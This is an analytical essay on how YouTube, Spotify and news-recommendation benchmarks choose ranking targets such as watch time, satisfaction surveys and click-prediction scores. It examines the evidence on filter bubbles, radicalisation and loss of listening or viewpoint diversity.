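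The predicted watch time of each video was an imperfect guide even to total watch time. In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Goodrow reports that demoting this kind of content raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on it. The ranking had favored videos that held people's attention in the moment but apparently made them watch less later.

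### Teaching a classifier to predict minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes the system YouTube used to increase watch time. It has the usual two stages. One neural network chooses candidate videos, and a second ranks them. The ranking objective was generally "a simple function of expected watch time per impression", where an impression is one display of one video to one person.

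The engineers predicted expected watch time with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as whether someone will click. It normally estimates the odds of a click, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of non-clicks. The engineers weighted each clicked impression by the time the person then spent watching and gave each unclicked impression a weight of 1.

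Suppose YouTube shows a video N times, k people click, and together they watch for T minutes. The weighted clicks add up to T and the non-clicks to N − k, so the model learns

odds = T / (N − k) = (T / N) × 1 / (1 − k/N).

The first factor, T/N, is the average watch time per impression, counting impressions without a click as zero. The second depends only on the click rate, k/N, and is close to 1 when clicks are rare. At a click rate of 2%, the odds exceed the true average by about 2%. The blogger srome checked this with simulated data in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*. When one impression in a thousand led to a click, the odds and the true average were both 0.058. When half did, the odds were 12.6, twice the true average of 6.3, as the formula predicts.

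An invented example shows how this objective treats a short video and a long one.

| | 3-minute video | 30-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 50 | 30 |
| Viewers who finish | 40 | 3 |
| Total minutes watched | 135 | 270 |
| Average minutes per impression | 0.135 | 0.270 |
| Odds the model learns | 135/950 = 0.142 | 270/970 = 0.278 |

The long video scores about twice as high, although fewer people choose it and nine in ten of them stop watching before the end. If all 50 people who clicked on the short video had finished it, its score would still be only 0.158. A news bulletin has the same disadvantage against a two-hour political talk show, regardless of their content.

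YouTube's 2012 promise to count the whole session would have reduced this bias toward long videos, since a viewer can watch several short videos in half an hour. A score based on watch time per impression doesn't count what the viewer watches next. The first network may have favored short videos, because it was trained on videos that users had completed, and short ones are easier to finish. By 2021 Goodrow was telling creators that the system might go by total minutes for one person and by the share of the video watched for another (Tubefilter 2021).

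Watch time also left much of the reward for clickbait in place, penalising only the clickbait that people quickly abandoned. Average minutes per impression equal the click rate multiplied by the average minutes per click, so a thumbnail that doubles the clicks doubles the score if the extra viewers stay as long as the others. In *Clickbait Works!*, Wilson used data that YouTube began giving creators in 2018 and found that click-through rate was by far the most important predictor of a new video's views. This is a correlation, and good videos may also have good thumbnails, but the formula would produce the same pattern.

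YouTube's engineers protected the range of what the site recommended by training the first network on a fixed number of examples per user, so that a small group of very active people would not dominate what it learned. On Facebook, by contrast, strongly partisan users probably had extra influence on the ranking because they commented more.

### Survey answers and likes

Goodrow acknowledged that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Both kinds of viewing count equally toward watch time. YouTube told Fortune (2019) that in 2016 it had changed its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

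In the surveys, people rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. YouTube counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. In the invented example, if satisfied viewers account for 80% of the short video's minutes and 30% of the long one's, the short video has 108 valued minutes and the long one has 81. This reverses their ranking by total watch time.

Most people never answer a survey. Covington and Adams had trained on viewing behaviour because they had several orders of magnitude more of it than survey answers. YouTube trained a model on the ratings it did receive to predict what everyone else would have said. The company keeps some answers out of the training data and checks the predictions against them. This tests the model's accuracy for people who answer surveys, but people who ignore them may have different tastes.

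*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranker that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals. The ranker combines these predictions by "weighted multiplication", using weights that staff tune by hand. People at YouTube therefore still decided how to balance viewers' satisfaction against longer viewing.

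One model has to make all these predictions, and learning to predict clicks can make it worse at predicting likes. The engineers gave it several small networks, called experts, and combined them differently for each kind of prediction. In live tests, a version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%, relative to a smaller conventional model. A conventional model of the same size as the new one raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%.

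The 2019 ranker still scores each video separately. Kumthekar and colleagues note that comparing pairs or whole lists of videos could make recommendations more diverse, but they rejected this because it would require scoring the candidates many times while a user waited. The extra computation was reason enough to reject the method, whether or not it would have reduced engagement.

### Correcting for position

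Clicks also depend on where the previous ranking placed a video. To correct for this, the 2019 system added a second, much smaller network whose only inputs are the video's position and the type of device. During training, the system adds the two networks' outputs to predict the click. The small network accounts for the part due to position, so the main one can learn how much people want the video. When YouTube ranks videos for users, it leaves the position blank.

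Suppose 8% of viewers click on a video in first place, 5% click on another video in ninth place, and the small network has learned that first place doubles the odds of a click. The first video's odds are 0.087, and halving them to remove the effect of position gives 0.043. The second video's odds are 0.053, so it should rank higher.

The engineers' paper reports that this correction raised engagement by 0.24%, but does not report its effect on diversity. Outside experts disagreed with YouTube about that effect. In *YouTube is experimenting with ways to make its algorithm even more addictive* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Jonas Kaiser of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said the correction might create more isolated communities at the fringes. Jonathan Albright of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism thought it was a good start against low-quality content but could in theory also favour extreme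 videos. YouTube said it expected fewer filter bubbles and more diverse recommendations. Either result is possible, since a correction that promotes overlooked videos can also match people more closely to what they already like.

### Rules for news, and the current targets

YouTube accepts that satisfaction is a poor guide on some subjects. Goodrow writes that people may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but the company doesn't want to recommend them. For news and information, it therefore overrides the usual signals. Human evaluators judge samples of videos, and a model trained on their judgements scores the rest. YouTube promotes videos that score as "authoritative" and demotes "borderline" ones, which come close to breaking its rules. YouTube says the demotions, which began in 2019, led to a 70% drop in US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels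 people don't subscribe to.

These rules can improve the accuracy of what people see without widening the range of sources. Evaluators answer several questions, including one about the speaker's reputation, which a new outlet has had little time to build. As an example of good practice, Goodrow describes a viewer who watches a video about COVID-19 vaccines and then gets videos from Vox and Bloomberg Quicktake. He adds that she will also see a comedy sketch and a talk about Super Mario. He calls this "personalized diversity", though what varies is the subject and format rather than the position on an issue.

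In its most recent statements, YouTube avoids naming a single target. A YouTube director named Beaupré told creators that the objective is long-term value to users, which the company judges by whether people come back and feel they got value from the platform. PPC Land quotes him as saying that "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value" and that YouTube doesn't want to assume all time is valuable. Coming back is still a form of engagement, though, and he gave no fixed weights for the different metrics. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, doubts that satisfaction comes first and cites the 2019 ranking paper as evidence that YouTube still prioritizes engagement. The paper leaves out the weights, so it can't show which has priority.

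Other companies also train on surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, 2026) describes a system in use on a short-video platform and reports that it brought "significant and stable business gains".

### Claims of radicalisation

Critics feared that these targets narrowed the political content people saw and moved them towards extremes. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube's recommendations appeared "to constantly up the stakes". The Wall Street Journal found that users who showed a political bias typically got recommendations that echoed it, often with more extreme views. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes filter bubbles from rabbit holes. A system creates a filter bubble when it mostly recommends content similar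 to a user's earlier choices, and a rabbit hole when the recommendations also become more extreme as the user keeps watching.

The early evidence came mainly from tracing links and comments. Ribeiro and colleagues, as described by Liu and colleagues, studied more than 330,000 videos and nearly 6 million commenters. They found that people who commented on moderately radical channels often went on to comment on "alt-right" ones, but they found no direct recommendations from mainstream media to the alt-right. They could not tell whether people had followed the algorithm or their own interests. According to *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, most studies of this kind did not account for personalisation.

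Later audits disagreed even about the direction of any bias. Brown and colleagues had real users log in to their own accounts and click through more than 20 recommendations. They found a modest correlation between users' ideology and the slant of what YouTube offered, and that recommendations leaned centre-right for everyone. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* based its conclusion on 360 bots with new accounts, divided equally among six political groups. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content. They also found that recommendations became only slightly more extreme as the accounts kept following them.

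### Separating the recommender from the viewer

Even if a bot finds extreme videos by following recommendations, the recommender may not have made viewing more extreme, because a similar person choosing freely might have watched even more extreme ones. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues made this comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023; published in PNAS in 2024). They selected 125 real viewing histories, 32 centrist and 93 with heavy far-right viewing, from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users whose viewing was recorded between October 2021 and December 2022.

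For each history, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The second always chose the top recommendation in the sidebar beside the current video, the third picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

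On average, the three bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for centrist histories and grew with the amount of far-right viewing. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate. Results were similar for far-left histories. The moderating effect was larger after several far-right videos in a row.

In a second experiment, bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar's recommendations looked like those of a centrist user, regardless of how many far-right videos the bot had watched. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

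These results are strong evidence against a rabbit hole on YouTube in early 2023, when the researchers ran the bots. They don't show that watch time was a harmless proxy, because by then YouTube had added satisfaction surveys and begun demoting borderline videos, and nobody outside the company can rerun the 2015 algorithm. The study also covers only desktop viewing, scores whole channels rather than single videos, and compresses months of viewing into two or three days.

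Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the copied histories as a record of people's preferences, but the real viewers had chosen many of those videos from recommendations. Years of earlier recommendations may also have shaped their tastes. The experiment measures what happens when someone stops choosing and lets the recommender decide, not how that person came to want far-right videos.

The main comparison uses average partisanship, which measures moderation rather than pluralism. A sidebar with one far-left, one centrist and one far-right video has the same average as a sidebar with three centrist ones. A recommender that replaced every partisan video with mainstream news would do well on this test while reducing the number of viewpoints. The sidebar quickly stops reflecting what a viewer used to watch, which is reassuring when someone is leaving the far right, but it also means that the sidebar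 closely follows the viewer's latest interest.

### Narrower recommendations and opinions

Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change attitudes. They built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, using videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about their views, returned a week later and started with an assigned video. After each video, the site offered four more. Some participants were offered three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other side. Others were offered two of each. Participants could choose up to five videos, and the average session lasted 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

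The more one-sided recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their opinions about policy, feelings towards the other party or trust in the media. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, and again found little effect. The choice of the first video did shift the views of moderates, so the survey questions could detect a change.

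Liu and colleagues made their recommendations more one-sided than YouTube's own, which partly avoided the problem that YouTube had already changed its algorithm. They stress that a single short session cannot rule out effects from years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Their "slanted" system also offered an opposing video every time, which a real filter bubble might not.

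### What a star rating leaves out

A satisfaction survey corrects several faults of watch time. It can show that a viewer regretted a long video, that a short one was worth her time, or that a thumbnail misled her. In each case she has watched the video, so she is in a good position to judge it.

Pluralism also depends on the mix of videos a viewer watches. Suppose she watches five commentaries supporting a rent freeze and gives each of them five stars. All of her viewing counts as valued watch time. If YouTube replaced one of the five with a landlord's argument against the freeze, and she gave it three stars, her valued watch time would fall. She might still be glad to have heard the argument, but the survey has no question about that. She also can't rate a video she was never offered. Predicting her ratings more accurately would not help, because it would only better identify the videos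 she will like.

But more varied news need not reduce engagement with YouTube much. In a later study, which Liu and colleagues summarise, Haroon and colleagues used simulated accounts and an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users to test ways to increase people's viewing of balanced news. Nudging the algorithm towards such news increased how much of it people watched and reduced the ideological imbalance, without lowering engagement. Nudging users had no observable effect on their news consumption. The extra news did not detectably change users' political attitudes.

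## Spotify: more listening and a narrower range

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised experiment run in 2019 on Spotify, an audio streaming service. Personalised podcast recommendations got more people listening but narrowed the range of what each listener heard. Listeners also became less like one another, so diversity across listeners rose. The podcasts covered all subjects, and most were outside politics.

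### Personalised or popular podcasts

The experiment ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 and included 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. They all saw a row of ten podcasts, "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the app's home screen. For 405,401 users, a neural network chose the ten by predicting which podcasts each person would follow, based on their music listening and demographic details. The other 447,536 saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country. The row disappeared once a user played or followed any podcast.

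Both lists were designed solely to increase podcast listening. The experiment therefore compares two ways of pursuing engagement, and its results show the effect of personalisation, not of replacing engagement with another target.

| Outcome | Personalised list compared with popular list |
|---|---|
| Users who played at least one podcast | +36.33% |
| Podcast streams per user | +28.90% |
| Diversity of each listener's podcasts | −11.51% |
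| Differences between listeners | +5.96% |
| Concentration of streams on the most popular podcasts | −7% |

All of the extra listening came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts. The number of listeners grew faster than the number of streams, so the average listener played about 5% fewer podcasts.

The 11.51% fall is hard to interpret because it covers only people who played a podcast, and personalisation changed who those people were. A newcomer who plays only one episode has little chance to show varied tastes. Spotify's *Lesson 4*, part of the company's course on running experiments, now warns against filtering results this way. To address the problem, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened whichever list they saw, and found a similar fall of 11.29%. When they included everyone and gave non-listeners a diversity of zero, average diversity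 rose by 21.16% because more people were listening.

### Measuring one listener and a whole audience

The researchers measured each listener's diversity with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread across categories. Spotify had 13 podcast categories, such as "True Crime" and "News & Politics". If s is the share of a person's listening in a category, then

entropy = −Σ s × ln(s),

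where the sum covers every category the person listened to. Entropy is zero when all the listening is in one category, and ln(n) when it is split evenly among n categories. In the experiment, the average among listeners was about 0.62 with the popular list and 0.55 with the personalised one. Someone who splits their time equally between two categories has an entropy of 0.69, so the range was already narrow with the popular list.

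The same formula works for a group's pooled listening. Suppose there are four people who listen for equal amounts of time, and four categories: news, comedy, sport and true crime.

| What the four people hear | Each person's entropy | Group's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All four split their time between news and comedy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Each hears a single category, different from the others' | 0 | 1.39 |
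| All four split their time equally among all four categories | 1.39 | 1.39 |

In the first row, each person's entropy is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2, or 0.69. The pooled shares are the same, so the group's entropy is also 0.69. In the second row, each person spends all their time on one category, so their entropy is −ln 1, or zero. The group spends a quarter of its time on each category, so its entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If a recommender moves these people from the first row to the second, each person's entropy falls to zero and the group's doubles.

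This is possible because, when everyone listens for the same amount of time,

group entropy = average individual entropy + difference between listeners.

The last term is a divergence, a type of measure that researchers also use to assess news recommendations. It is zero in the first and third rows, where everyone's listening is identical, and 1.39 in the second. Personalisation can reduce individual entropy and still increase the group's if the divergence rises by more than the average individual entropy falls.

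Holtz and colleagues' measure of aggregate diversity, which rose from 0.710 to 0.753, compares each person's mix of categories with the average mix. It could rise without the audience as a whole covering the categories more evenly. They did not report the entropy of the group's pooled listening, which would measure that evenness. The fall in concentration is separate evidence that listening spread out, though across individual podcasts rather than categories. Similarly, Zielnicki and colleagues estimate from Netflix data that replacing the service's personalised recommendations with a popularity ranking would increase the concentration of viewing by 42.5%.

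### Narrower individuals are not inevitable

Other research has found the reverse pattern, in which each person's choices become more varied while the audience as a whole becomes more uniform. In the example, this would be a move from the second row to the first. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which a recommender reduced aggregate diversity while individual diversity stayed the same or rose slightly. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports the same combination for all but one of the algorithms it tested on simulated shoppers. In the simulation, niche products sold more units but did not reach a wider set of customers.

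The effect of recommendations also depends on the kind of product. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that in simulations based on the music service Last.fm, heavier use of recommendations made individual listening much more diverse with every algorithm tested. With Amazon data, the effects were mild and varied between algorithms. These simulations compare heavier with lighter use of recommendations, whereas everyone in Spotify's test saw recommendations of some kind.

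Aridor and colleagues found that both kinds of diversity rose when Netflix improved its recommender. But they counted individual titles, and a viewer who watches twelve crime dramas instead of ten has seen more titles without seeing more kinds of programme.

### What the two measures mean for pluralism

Suppose the four categories in the example were positions on immigration. The group's entropy is equally high in the second and third rows, but in the second row each citizen hears only one position. A society can therefore hold many views that few of its members ever hear.

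In the first row, everyone hears the same two positions, which gives people something in common to argue about. But the other two positions have no audience, and their supporters may stop making programmes. Individual entropy doesn't reflect that loss, because each person's score would be the same if different people heard different pairs. Pluralism needs views to survive and to reach people who don't already hold them, so a service would have to track both measures.

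The Spotify figures cannot show whether personalisation narrowed anyone's political views, because the study treated "News & Politics" as a single category. A listener who heard the same opinion from a comedian and a sports presenter would count as more diverse than one who had swapped comedy and sport for five political podcasts with different outlooks. Holtz and colleagues think that data with political labels might show a similar pattern, but they did not test this.

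Podcasts also differ in how many category labels they have, because producers choose their own. Spotify's data split each stream equally among a podcast's categories. "World's Best Parents" has four labels, so someone who plays only that podcast has the same entropy score as someone who plays four single-label podcasts on different subjects equally often. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall in individual diversity came from people choosing podcasts with fewer labels.

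### After the recommendations stopped

The effects faded quickly after the experiment, and some disappeared. Holtz and colleagues tracked listening until 17 July 2019 and concluded that, on average, people went back to the habits they would have had without the personalised list. Users with that list had followed 51% more podcasts during the experiment, but the extra follows did not sustain the difference in listening. On X, by contrast, the accounts that people followed through the ranked feed still affected what they saw after they stopped using that feed.

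The later weeks are weak evidence for this, however. Spotify removed the row briefly after the test, then gave the personalised version to everyone in late May, in a less prominent place. Both groups then had the same kind of recommendations, so their listening might have converged even if the original effect would otherwise have lasted. The test also covered only one row of podcasts for two weeks, so it cannot show the effects of years of personalised listening.

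### Diverse listeners and subscriptions

Narrower listening could eventually lead Spotify to lose subscribers. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) studied the music habits of more than 100 million users. It used 850 million playlists to place songs on a kind of map, with songs that often share a playlist close together, and measured how tightly each person's songs clustered. The paper called people with tight clusters "specialists" and people with loose ones "generalists". It did not rely on entropy, which ignores how similar two items are. Someone who plays two Beatles songs gets the same entropy score as someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

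Generalists were more likely to stay than specialists. Among the least active subscribers, the share who left within a year was 30 percentage points above the overall average for specialists and 5 points above it for generalists. Among highly active subscribers, it was 3 points above average for specialists and 7 points below for generalists. Generalists who used the free version were also up to 35 points more likely to start paying.

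Music that algorithms selected was usually less diverse than music users chose themselves. Users who broadened their listening over a year relied less on algorithms as they did so. All of these findings are correlations. People who love music may both explore widely and keep paying, in which case recommending more variety to other users would not make those users stay.

Anderson and colleagues also ran a one-week randomised test with 540,000 free users. Ranking songs by similarity to the user's taste, rather than by popularity, increased the number of songs played by 25.66% for specialists and 10.03% for generalists. A team that judged the test on songs played would therefore choose the narrower, similarity-based recommendations for both groups.

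If variety does help to keep subscribers, that choice could lose money, because subscribers pay the same fee however much they listen. Suppose a narrower recommender increases listening by 5% but raises the share of subscribers who leave each year from 20% to 22%. A two-week test with 20,000 people in each group would clearly show the extra listening. But about 190 people would leave with the new version and 170 with the old one, a gap that could easily be chance. Over a full year, the gap would be 400. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer values diversity for its own sake, but here even a company that cared only about revenue would have reason to measure it.

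### Spotify's account of failing proxies

Schultzberg's *When Proxy Metrics Break*, an article for Spotify updated in May 2026, describes a similar problem with the company's own metrics. Spotify's long-term goal is often retention, which takes months to measure, so teams use quicker signals, such as how many songs people like. A person who likes a song probably means to come back to it, so more likes can indicate that the recommender has improved.

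A larger or animated like button can produce more likes from people who are no more attached to the music. Retention could even fall if they return to a library full of songs they don't love. Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, has seen teams ship changes that raised a proxy by 20%, only to find later that the long-term measure had barely moved. By then, a team may already have received credit for a good quarter and moved on to other work.

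He recommends using several different proxies and keeping 10% of users on the old version for several weeks after a launch to measure retention at about six weeks. This would catch some harmful changes, but not a loss of diversity that affects subscriptions only after a year or not at all.

Listening diversity correlates with retention, so it could itself become a proxy. But a team could raise it by adding a few tracks from unrelated genres to everyone's playlists, which might not improve retention.

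Evidence from other companies suggests that short tests are usually less misleading than this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that a change with a positive short-term effect seldom has a negative long-term one, except in particular cases such as changes to content quality. In a review of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Two months is still much shorter than the year over which Anderson and colleagues measured departures.

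A short test can also understate a benefit. Sigerson and colleagues describe a YouTube experiment in which more diverse homepage recommendations increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day. The effect grew over more than four months. Participants also said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily use takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. A two-week test of a more varied feed would therefore miss most of any gain in daily use.

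### Newer targets at Spotify

Spotify's researchers have since tried to optimise for longer-term listening and for discovery. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender that combines the chance that someone will try an item with a forecast of how strong a habit they will form. This should favour podcasts that people return to over those they try once. But optimising for longer-term listening does not in itself widen anyone's range, because a listener can form a lasting habit with five podcasts that share the same outlook.

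*Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) reports that GLIDE, a recommender based on a large language model, increased listening outside people's usual podcasts by up to 5.4% and discovery of new shows by up to 14.3% in tests with millions of users. These metrics measure novelty, which is closer to diversity than total listening is, but someone who follows three true-crime podcasts and tries a fourth still counts as discovering a new show.

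Spotify has also worked on including diversity directly in its recommendations. In *Shifting Consumption towards Diverse Content on Music Streaming Platforms*, Hansen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) found that optimising models for user satisfaction increased satisfaction but reduced diversity. They then compared several ways of adding diversity, such as mixing varied songs into the ranked list or rewarding the model for recommending them. They defined diversity by how far a song was from the user's usual taste and how popular it was, neither of which depends on what the song is about.

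## News benchmarks that reward predicting clicks

Most academic researchers have no audience to experiment on, unlike Spotify, which could test a podcast recommender on hundreds of thousands of its own listeners. They instead test recommenders offline, on records of past clicks. *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* (Jannach and Bauer, 2020) examined 117 papers on recommender systems from two large AI conferences and found that over 92% relied entirely on offline tests. In news, most of the records come from a few public datasets, and the scores used with them influence which methods researchers develop.

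Newspapers then adopt some of these methods. During Denmark's 2022 general election, the tabloid Ekstra Bladet used two recommenders whose algorithms researchers had developed on public datasets (van Drunen and Vrijenhoek, 2025). Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg found that the personalised recommendations showed readers softer news and less varied topics, people and issues, although the differences were subtle. Ekstra Bladet trained both systems on its own readers' behaviour, so the benchmarks are not the only possible cause.

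### Scoring a list of five articles

A typical news benchmark starts with a log of visits to a site. Each entry lists the articles the site displayed and marks the ones the reader clicked. Researchers train a model on one part of the log and hold back the rest. For each held-back visit, the model ranks the displayed articles by how likely the reader was to click them, and the researchers score this ranking against the actual clicks.

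AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen clicked article ranks above a randomly chosen unclicked one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing averages 0.5. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, gives more credit for clicked articles near the top. A clicked article in position r earns 1/log₂(r + 1) points, and nDCG is the total divided by the highest total possible. nDCG@5 counts only the first five positions.

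In an invented example, a site displays five articles and the reader clicks on two, a football match report and a transfer rumour.

| Position | Points if clicked | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | Match report (clicked) | Match report (clicked) |
| 2 | 0.631 | Council budget | Column for a wind farm |
| 3 | 0.500 | Transfer rumour (clicked) | Council budget |
| 4 | 0.431 | Recipe | Transfer rumour (clicked) |
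| 5 | 0.387 | Column for a wind farm | Recipe |
| AUC | | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| nDCG | | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Pairing each of the two clicked articles with each of the three unclicked ones gives six pairs. Ranking A orders five of them correctly, so its AUC is 5/6. Its clicked articles score 1.5 out of a possible 1.631, so its nDCG is 0.92. Ranking B puts public affairs articles in two of the top three places and scores lower on both measures. The log shows only that the reader passed over those articles on one visit, with the headlines and layout she saw then.

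Suppose the newspaper had also published a column against the wind farm, but its old system did not display it. A model that may only reorder the five displayed articles cannot recommend this column. If the benchmark allowed any article, the column would count as unclicked, even though the reader never had the chance to click on it. Adding it to ranking A in second place would then lower the AUC to 0.75 and the nDCG to 0.88.

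### Microsoft's MIND

Microsoft released the most widely used of these datasets, MIND, in 2020. It covers about 160,000 English-language articles and a million users of the news aggregator MSN News over six weeks in late 2019. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek counted 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender, and 98 of them used MIND.

For each visit, MIND records the time, the user's earlier clicks, the articles displayed and those clicked. For each article, it gives a title, a summary, a category and the names mentioned, but not the full text. It originally linked to the articles, but the links had expired by May 2025. It has no labels for viewpoints and no information about who the users are.

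Microsoft's announcement of a competition based on MIND, with a top prize of $10,000, raised the problem of filter bubbles. Microsoft's *MIND probe* asked whether measures of a good recommendation might include diversity and "political" balance. The final ranking nevertheless depended on AUC, according to the technical report *MIND News Recommendation Challenge 2020*. The competition never closed, and in September 2026 the top three scores listed on CodaLab's *MIND News Recommendation Competition* (2020) were 0.7272, 0.7257 and 0.7256. If these are AUC scores, the leader orders about 16 more pairs correctly in every 10,000 than the third-place entry.

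In *Do you MIND?*, Vrijenhoek (2023) examined what models trained on this data recommend. She ran two models that Microsoft supplies, LSTUR and NRMS, and compared the categories of their top eight articles with those at earlier stages.

| Category | All articles | Displayed | Clicked | LSTUR's top 8 | NRMS's top 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 30.5% | 23.3% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| Sport | 31.4% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
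| Lifestyle | 4.4% | 17.1% | 17.8% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Finance | 5.8% | 6.9% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 2.9% |

The mix of articles changed most before either model ran. MSN's choice of which articles to display roughly quadrupled the share of lifestyle articles and halved that of sport, and Microsoft has not explained how it chose them. The models then moved the mix towards what people had clicked, as their training target requires. NRMS still put a news article first 28% of the time, so the models did not simply push news down the page. A quarter of the lists had ten articles or fewer, so their top eight could differ little from what MSN had displayed.

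### The 2024 RecSys Challenge

Ekstra Bladet supplied a richer dataset for the 2024 RecSys Challenge, an annual competition held with the main academic conference on recommender systems. *EB-NeRD* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) describes the data, which cover 1.1 million users and about 125,000 articles. Most of the activity is from six weeks in spring 2023. Unlike MIND, the dataset includes the full text of articles, how long people read and how far they scrolled. It also has automatic labels for topic and sentiment, but none for viewpoint.

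Other gaps make the clicks hard to interpret. *Recommendations for the Recommenders* (Heitz, Inel and Vrijenhoek, 2024) points out that the data do not show how prominently each article appeared, how the site chose the articles for each visit, or whether the collection includes everything Ekstra Bladet published. The newspaper shuffled the displayed articles in the log to remove position bias. This hides their original order, but the log still includes clicks that articles got because they were at the top of the page.

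The organisers wanted the challenge to address editorial values as well as accuracy. They measured every entry's diversity and its mix of categories and sentiment, but chose the winner by AUC alone. The table shows some of the teams' methods, several of which were parts of larger entries. "Diversity" is how much the articles in a recommended list differ from one another, and "coverage" is the share of available articles that the method recommended to anyone.

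| Method | AUC | Diversity | Coverage | Share of "news" articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (winning team) | 0.886 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 13.0% |
| CatBoost (winning team) | 0.881 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 45.7% |
| CatBoost, query-level version (runner-up) | 0.879 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 9.1% |
| HUIM (runner-up) | 0.873 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.6% |
| NRMS | 0.610 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 10.2% |
| Random order | 0.500 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 16.0% |

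*Why Design Choices Matter in Recommender Systems* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2025) draws attention to how much recommendations vary between methods with similar accuracy. The methods from the top two teams differ by only 0.013 in AUC, but the share of "news" in their recommendations ranges from 0.6% to 45.7%. A newspaper that chose among them by AUC would be making a large editorial decision without noticing. The winning team's CatBoost model also produced more varied lists than random selection did, which is evidence against the idea that accuracy always reduces diversity.

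These comparisons are preliminary. Teams prepared their data differently, and the organisers ran each method once. They calculated AUC from real visits but measured the metrics in the other columns on an artificial task, in which every method chose from the same 250 new articles.

Heitz and two colleagues entered a system designed to favour less popular articles. It moves in three steps from a reader to an article she clicked, to someone else who clicked it, and to another article that person clicked. The more people have clicked an article, the more the system lowers its score. On real visits, the system could choose from only about eleven articles on average, and many could not be reached in three steps, in which case it ranked the newest first. Its AUC was 0.5005, no better than guessing.

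That result is weak evidence that the challenge punished diversity, because the method mainly failed to connect readers with the articles available. Its diversity score of 0.755 was also lower than that of the winning team's CatBoost model. The stronger complaint is about incentives. Heitz and colleagues call the challenge "a missed opportunity" and recommend that organisers clearly define the values they care about, create separate leaderboards for them, and test the best entries live. The 2017 challenge included live tests.

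Kruse and colleagues explain that they set no target for diversity because researchers don't yet know which measures correspond to socially relevant outcomes. A poorly chosen diversity measure could have become another misleading target. Researchers can still report several measures together, and *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides open-source software for this.

### Missing data and proposed remedies

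Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek argued in October 2025 that public datasets make it harder to design recommenders that promote diversity. A model cannot learn to offer several viewpoints if nobody has labelled the viewpoints in its training data. When a dataset becomes a benchmark, its users also adopt its definition of success. A Dutch system that explained the news well to both experts and beginners might do badly on the MIND benchmark, because the system's score would depend on what MSN's users clicked in 2019.

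The news datasets MIND and Ekstra Bladet, and the older Adressa from Norway and Globo from Brazil, have no ready-made labels for viewpoint. The Ekstra Bladet data were deliberately collected to avoid elections, when the range of political news may matter most. All four datasets cover three months or less, which is too short to study whether a recommender gradually makes readers more tolerant or better informed.

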